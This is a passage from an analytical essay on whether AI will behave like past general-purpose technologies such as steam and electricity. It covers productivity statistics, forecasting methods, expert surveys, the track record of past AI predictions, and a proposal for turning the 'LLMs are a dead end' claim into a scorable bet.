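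The J-curve can explain away any disappointing number, because anyone can read weak productivity as a sign of hidden investment. In the last two rows of the table, a company whose reorganisation will fail has the same figures for the first two years as one whose reorganisation will succeed. Measuring the investment separately would be more convincing, for example by recording the hours that companies spend on training and redesign, and then checking whether those that invested more also gained more a few years later.

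### Whether the category is any good

Steam, electricity and computers may not have enough in common for us to learn anything about AI from them. The economic historian Alexander Field and others argue that "general-purpose technology" is a loose category, and that people decide what belongs in it only in hindsight.

Even economists who like the idea share part of this worry. David and Wright discuss a list of general-purpose technologies by Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw that includes the waterwheel, railways, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet, along with ways of organising work such as the factory system. The historian of technology Nathan Rosenberg added chemical engineering. David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They would treat some as branches of a larger one. For example, they treat the assembly line as a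 branch of electrification, since electric motors made it easier to run.

Hindsight causes a more serious problem for forecasts, because the delays of 40 and 80 years come from technologies that succeeded. In the 2000s some economists proposed nanotechnology as the next general-purpose technology, but few people now consider it as important as electricity. After ten years of small effects, a technology that will succeed can look much like one that will disappoint. The history of electricity therefore shows that slow effects don't rule out a revolution, but it gives no reason to expect one.

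It also isn't clear that the criteria would have identified these technologies early enough to be useful. Someone who applied them to steam in 1800, three decades after Watt's patent, would have found an engine used mostly to pump mines and spin cotton, and probably wouldn't have classed it as general-purpose. An observer of electricity in 1904 would have had stronger evidence, because its share of factory power had roughly doubled in five years, from about 5% to 11%.

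Economists can test whether a technology has broad effects without deciding whether it belongs on the list of general-purpose technologies. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished growth like yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, from growth like mushrooms, which come up in scattered places for unrelated reasons. The speedup in the 13 industry groups in the 1920s looks like yeast. If AI is having the same kind of effect, productivity should speed up in most industries that use it, not only in software.

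### Gordon and Mokyr on future growth

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubts that today's inventions can match those of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, because electric light, running water and the car changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. His Northwestern colleague Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, replied to him that December in his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2025). Mokyr says pessimists believe that inventors have already picked most of the low-hanging fruit, so future inventions will cost more and change less. They also expect public debt and an ageing population to slow growth further.

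Mokyr accepts that some research points that way. One of his slides shows "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the finding that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending roughly halved every nine years from 1950 to 2010.

He answers that science keeps making taller ladders. He separates knowledge of what is true from knowledge of how to do things, and argues that each increases the other. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump, and their work led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister made microscope lenses that showed bacteria clearly, which helped biologists establish that germs cause disease.

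Mokyr thinks AI is the next such tool and calls it "a fabulous RA" (research assistant). One of his slides shows a paragraph ChatGPT wrote in under 20 seconds praising AI research assistants, but that is not much evidence. He also cites GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. GNoME is not an LLM, so it supports optimism about AI in general more than about LLMs. The mathematical proofs of 2026, which came after his lecture, are better evidence that LLMs can add to knowledge of what is true. They have not yet led to better products, and that step can be slow. Papin made his model 64 years after Torricelli's discovery, and steam had its largest effect on growth more than a century after that.

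Alexander Oettl of the Georgia Institute of Technology has looked at where research gets stuck. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026), he divides it into choosing a question, finding an idea, working out a design and testing it. AI can search billions of molecules for a promising drug, but that doesn't shorten the clinical trials, which cost about $2 billion for each drug. He writes research productivity as the product of four terms,

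$$\omega=\alpha\beta\gamma\delta,$$

one for each stage, and says that a bottleneck at any stage holds back the whole process.

His formula doesn't quite fit that description. If design ($\gamma$) became ten times more productive, $\omega$ would rise tenfold even if trials ($\delta$) didn't improve. If each stage instead limited how many projects could pass through it, productivity would equal the smallest of the four terms, and faster design would add nothing once trials were the limit. Drug research is probably somewhere between these two cases, because better candidates should fail less often in trials. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth depends on where most research falls between them.

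Oettl also cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41 million scientific papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, although productive scientists may also be quicker to try new tools. The range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. That is a small change, but it suggests that AI may so far help scientists more with problems already within reach than with harder ones.

Mokyr worries most about politics. Institutions usually adapted to new technology in the past, but slowly, and he fears that technology now changes too fast for them. He also lists populism, hostility to immigrants and economic nationalism as threats to science. Growth could therefore be as slow as Gordon expects even if Mokyr is right that good ideas remain. A clear reversal of Eroom's law would be good evidence for Mokyr, and it would appear years before any change in national growth.

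### AI in the figures for 2026

The first criterion, use across most of the economy, is the easiest to check. People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Demand for AI skills is rising across industries. But Oettl thinks most companies are still adding AI to their old procedures, like the factory owners who replaced one large engine with one large motor.

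Economists have found clear gains in particular tasks. Oettl lists studies in which AI made customer-support staff 15% more productive and programmers 56% faster. Such gains are much smaller across a whole economy. If AI saves 15% of the cost of tasks that make up a tenth of all work, it saves 1.5% overall, or 0.3% a year if companies take five years to adopt it. That would be a bit less than steam added a year at its peak. The estimate rises if AI helps with more tasks or saves more on each, and both have been changing quickly.

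The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth is at the low end of the range for the past two years, faster than the 1.4% a year of 1974 to 1990 but slower than the 2.4% of 1996 to 2001. These figures show no obvious J-curve dip or boom.

A single year's figure could hardly show either. Suppose that productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The average over $n$ years then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ points. For a contribution of $d$ points to be twice the standard error, we need

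$$n=\left(\frac{2}{d}\right)^2.$$

A contribution as large as steam's at its peak, about 0.4 points, would take 25 years to stand out, while one as large as computers' in the late 1990s, about 1.8 points, would stand out within two years. These estimates assume we know how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which we don't. The 2026 figure is therefore weak evidence against claims that AI is already transforming the American economy, and almost no evidence for or against a contribution of a few tenths of a point.

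Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. On 10 November the panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). The 12 members, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, found no sign of AI's economic impact in national data or companies' returns. They also found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed that of earlier booms.

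The panel's two findings need different explanations. A modest effect on national productivity would be hard to see this early. Weak returns are more troubling for investors, but a technology can benefit the public without making them money. Many people who bought British railway shares in the 1840s lost money, yet railways accounted for about two-thirds of steam's contribution to growth between 1850 and 1870. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to American consumers than they paid for it. Neither company accounts nor productivity statistics include that benefit.

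Constantin reports the panel's finding that one chip supplier, Nvidia, accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, this could be a problem if it reflects how the value of AI is divided, because a company that pays most of its gains to the suppliers of chips and models has less reason to redesign its own work. Falling AI prices and competition among suppliers would help.

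The evidence on the third criterion, further invention by users, is mixed. Mathematicians have gained a powerful tool and programmers have changed how they work, but Stanford HAI still calls the evidence on economy-wide productivity "early and mixed". AI fits the general-purpose pattern better than most technologies do four years after reaching the public, judging by how widely people use it and how fast it improves, but the productivity figures cannot yet confirm this.

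### What productivity cannot show about intelligence

With enough years of data, these methods can show when AI affected the economy and how many industries it changed, but not whether LLMs lead to general intelligence. A generally intelligent system that cost $1 million an hour to run would hardly affect the productivity figures, while an LLM that never learned a new job could still change them substantially.

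But general intelligence could shorten the delays by helping companies reorganise. Electrification was slow partly because architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories, one building at a time. If AI did half of the reorganising in the J-curve example, the company's output would dip by 5% instead of 10%.

It would do less to remove the other cause of delay, which was that the old factories still worked. A company with a serviceable database and a ten-year supply contract has the same reason to wait as the owner of a sound steam-driven mill. If AI's effects are going to come faster than electricity's did, the first clear sign will probably be new companies with no old systems taking business from established ones in several industries at once.

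## How forecasters judge such claims

Forecasters have to give a date or a probability before the productivity figures that economic historians can wait for exist. Most look up how often similar things happened in the past, extend a trend, or ask experts. For AI, these methods give very different answers, and so can two people who use the same method.

### One question, three answers

A forecaster who reasons from past cases has to pick a reference class, the set of cases that resemble the present one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled that he and some colleagues planned a school textbook in the 1970s and expected to finish it in about two years. One of them knew of similar teams, about 40% of which had never finished. The rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team took eight.

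The method worked because everyone could agree which teams were similar, but people disagree about which cases are similar to AI. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2036, AI will do half of the work that American office workers did in 2026.

Someone who classes AI with general-purpose technologies might look at steam, electricity and computers. ChatGPT will be 14 years old in 2036, and none of the three was doing half of the work it eventually took over 14 years after its first customers got it. If something happened in $s$ of $n$ past cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens next time at

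$$P=\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The rule keeps a forecaster from treating three failures as proof that a thing can't happen. With $s=0$ and $n=3$, it gives 20%.

Another forecaster might group the claim with past promises about AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Suppose the forecaster collects 20 such promises whose dates have passed, and all of them failed. The rule then gives about 5%.

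A third forecaster might prefer recent benchmark trends. In February 2026, the best model succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person 12 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or roughly 170 times as long. If METR's original trend continues, with task length doubling every seven months, models would reach a working year in mid-2030. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would bring the date forward to spring 2028, and infers from this trend a median of three years to AGI. The slower trend would have to last another 4.3 years to reach a working year. Lindy's Law, which Alexander uses, gives a seven-year-old trend a 62% chance of lasting that long.

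| AI belongs with | Evidence | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Past promises of AI | 20 promises, none kept on time (an invented count) | 5% |
| General-purpose technologies | 3 technologies, none fast enough | 20% |
| Recent benchmark trends | Task length doubling every seven months | 62%, if year-long software tasks stand for office work |

There is no formula for choosing between these rows, but they partly answer different questions. First AI has to be able to do the work, and then offices have to hand it over to AI. Steam engines and electric motors worked long before most factories used them, so their history is mainly evidence about the second step, while benchmarks are evidence only about the first. Multiplying 62% by 20% gives about 12%, but this assumes the steps are independent, which is doubtful because offices would probably adopt a very capable system sooner.

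The reference class of broken promises mostly shows how often confident people are wrong about AI. It also leaves out promises that came true late. In the 1950s, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40. Anyone who used this reference class to forecast AI's performance in mathematics in 2025 would have done very badly.

### How far a trend reaches

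A benchmark trend is useful only if the benchmark resembles the work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available at the start of September 2026, the benchmarks implied a task length of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

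Part of the reason may be how benchmarks score the work. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code recent agents wrote that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

If task lengths grow tenfold a year, a constant gap of a factor of 33 delays the date at which models reach a given length by only a year and a half. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that METR's task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because people vary in how long they take. At the same rate of growth, that error would shift the date by about four months. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

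But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continued, the gap would widen and the dates would slip by many years. Four months of data from one company can't establish that it will continue, and critics have replied that some of the internal tasks may be impossible or that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. The slower growth is still the best reason to distrust the 62% in the table.

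Forecasters who rely on a single benchmark can also miss an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures, and three showed faster progress from around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML V2, rose in a straight line throughout. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories haven't concentrated on in recent training.

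### Whether scaling is running out

On 10 November 2026, Stanford's AI100 panel concluded that scaling, which had driven the main advances of the past five years, was reaching its limits. New high-quality data was running short, and computing power for the leading models cost too much. As Constantin reports, the panel thinks further progress will depend on better algorithms and longer reasoning, with models getting smaller. (It also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.)

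Two weeks later METR published what looks like the opposite finding. OpenAI had released loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

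Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the error that pretraining reduces, averaged over the tokens of a test text. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) points out that it measures how well a model predicts the next token, not how well it does tasks. If the loss is $\ell$, then $e^{-\ell}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the right tokens. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses give average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. Small differences multiply with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the true text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

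In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards this number as the key to progress in AI. He argues that the methods developers add later mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Loss tends to fall as models become more useful, but it leaves out a lot.

The clearest evidence of this is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. Ivanov, in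 *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked at reasoning models with downloadable weights and estimated that capability scores at equal loss rose about half as fast over time as the scores of the best of these models.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss can't show whether the model will learn a new job after release, because the test doesn't require it to learn anything. OpenAI's sample is also all code, so it contains little about kitchens or clients. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the figures came out.

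The sudden bend can be explained without assuming that AI is speeding up its own development. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Simple arithmetic supports this. If the model at 0.76 dates from about September 2026, loss fell by 0.15 in the three and a half years after GPT-4, or about 0.043 a year, which is twice METR's earlier rate rather than seven times. Mowshowitz adds that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens could have distorted the curve, and that the test sample is small, though he doubts that the whole bend is an artefact.

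Two broader capability indexes show no such bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which give them more room to think.

The panel and METR can therefore both be right. Falling loss shows that pretraining is still improving, at least at OpenAI. But better algorithms also reduce loss, so it could fall even if data were scarce and computing power expensive, and the panel expected progress to come from algorithms. Constantin's headline that scaling is "running out of road" is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's figures if readers take it to mean that progress in pretraining is ending.

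The main lesson for a forecaster is that the forecast depends heavily on where the trend line starts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take about half a year at the rate since February, or about three years at the earlier rate. Anyone who drew the line in late 2025 would have thought that even 0.76 was years away.

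### What the surveys asked

A panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). People often cite this figure as the share of AI researchers who don't expect LLMs to lead to AGI, but the question was different.

The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is narrower than the article itself, which refers to existing AI systems. The original question covered all current approaches, not only LLMs, but was only about scaling them up. Someone who expected AGI from an LLM with a new kind of memory could have answered "very unlikely", and so could LeCun, who wants to replace LLMs altogether.

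*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that the survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% company employees. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the mix of respondents is a bigger worry. Company researchers had seen results that academics hadn't, but they also had a financial interest in optimism. The answer "unlikely" is also vague, since someone who gave scaling a 30% chance of leading to AGI might choose it, and that would be a very serious chance. The survey is decent evidence that in early 2025 most researchers, at least in universities, doubted that scaling would be enough, but it is weak evidence about LLMs that include everything the laboratories have added since.

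*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, describes a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations for numerical forecasts. The survey also includes the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In the first surveys, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble the "rapid" scenario, the closest to what the heads of AI companies predict, and a 28% chance that it would most resemble the slow scenario, in which AI stays near its 2025 level. Computer scientists, economists and people in industry gave much the same answers, so none of these groups seems to know something the others don't.

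Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's survey of April and May 2026, which included a question about AGI. It defines AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

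The typical answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so a headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate them. The chance reaches 50% around 2057. Multiplying medians this way gives only an approximation. The question also doesn't cover whether the qualifying system will be an LLM, so the answers can't show whether the 76% has changed.

Among experts surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The 2026 survey closed in May, well before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

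### The record of past forecasts

A survey is only as good as the forecasters in it, and AI forecasters have missed in both directions.

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is harder to score than it looks. He said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that people should stop training them. The number of radiologists has since grown. That growth doesn't measure whether deep learning does better than they do, but a student who followed his advice would have stayed out of a growing profession.

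Driverless cars have a similar history. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but there were none of the kind he described. Waymo does run a driverless taxi service, but it arrived years late and only in some cities.

Rodney Brooks was more cautious and has kept better records. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every New Year's Day since. Many say "no earlier than" a given date; he doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, for instance. His cautious predictions about driverless cars were much more accurate than the industry's. But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if progress is fast, so a pessimist will score well in a slow decade. Brooks also does the scoring himself, and the result isn't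 always clear. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. LLMs became famous at about the right time, but they are a form of deep learning, so an outside judge might well be unable to decide whether he was right.

In mathematics, forecasters have mostly been too pessimistic. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median answer was 60%, with a quarter of the experts below 30% and a quarter above 81%. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about a year later.

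A 60% forecast is neither right nor wrong, so forecasters often use the Brier score,

$$B=(p-o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The median expert scores 0.16, an expert who said 30% scores 0.49, and one who said 81% scores about 0.04.

The median score looks respectable because the question ran to 2040. If the chance had been the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 would mean about 6% in the first year. Most of the experts presumably thought the early years less likely than the later ones, so the speed should have surprised them even more than a 6% chance implies.

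Experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. By October 2026, AI had passed both marks, though on a revised set of problems. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

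These cases suggest that testable abilities tend to arrive sooner than people expect, while changes on streets or in hospitals take longer. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for 2026 fits this fairly well, since it was much more accurate about technology than about its social effects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits it with predicting the move from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents, as well as the size of the largest training run of 2024. But measurable progress in 2025 was slower than Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted in AI 2027, so the pattern has exceptions. These are also famous forecasts, which may include too many spectacular misses because people remember those better than dull successes.

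### Turning "dead end" into a question

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months. Six months later that was false of code in general, but Amodei then said it was true within Anthropic and some companies it works with. He had not specified in March whose code he meant, and people are still arguing about it.

"LLMs are a dead end" is worse, because it has no date. It can turn out false if an LLM becomes generally intelligent, but no year will ever come in which it has turned out true. To score the claim, both sides have to agree beforehand on a task, a date, a definition of "LLM" and a judge. One possible version, with invented numbers, looks like this:

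| Part | Loose version | Version that a judge could use |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General intelligence | Learn 40 office jobs, drawn at random from job listings after the system's release. The system gets the same documents, tools and four weeks of corrections as a new employee, and does at least as well as the typical one in 32 of the jobs |
| Date | Ever | By 31 December 2032 |
| LLM | Language models | A system whose largest network first learned to predict text. Later training, tools and notes are allowed, but a separately trained world model is not |
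| Judge | Whoever is arguing | Three people whom both sides choose in advance, and who don't know which work came from the system |

The jobs are drawn after a system's release so that its developers can't train it for them. The four weeks test whether it can learn on the job, an ability that LeCun, Sutton and Patel all think language models lack. The Forecasting Research Institute's question is also well defined, but it limits cost, so a capable system could fail because it is too expensive. This version has no cost limit because it measures only ability. If nobody runs the trial, the question should be void rather than count as a failure.

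A "no" in 2032 would still not prove the dead-end claim, because it would fit Karpathy's slow programme equally well. The two sides therefore also need to ask whether the first system to pass meets the definition of an LLM. LeCun loses on that question if it does, and wins if the first to pass is a system built around a world model, say in 2035, even if LLMs have transformed every office by then. Nobody can score the question until some system passes.

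The definition of "LLM" will cause the most trouble. A laboratory could pass by adding a small world model to an LLM, and under the table's wording that success would count for the critics. An enthusiast would have some grounds to object if the LLM had performed nearly all of the task. The two sides could agree to rerun the trial with the world model switched off.

The critic and the enthusiast also have to give different probabilities, or the result can't show whose forecast was better. If both answer 40%, they may agree about LLMs and disagree only about what "dead" means. Suppose instead that the critic gives an LLM a 10% chance of passing by 2032 and the enthusiast gives it 70%. If it passes, the critic's Brier score is 0.81 and the enthusiast's is 0.09, where lower is better. If it fails, the scores are 0.01 and 0.49. Luck can have a large effect on a single question, so a dozen would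 be better, including some about kitchens and some due within a year.
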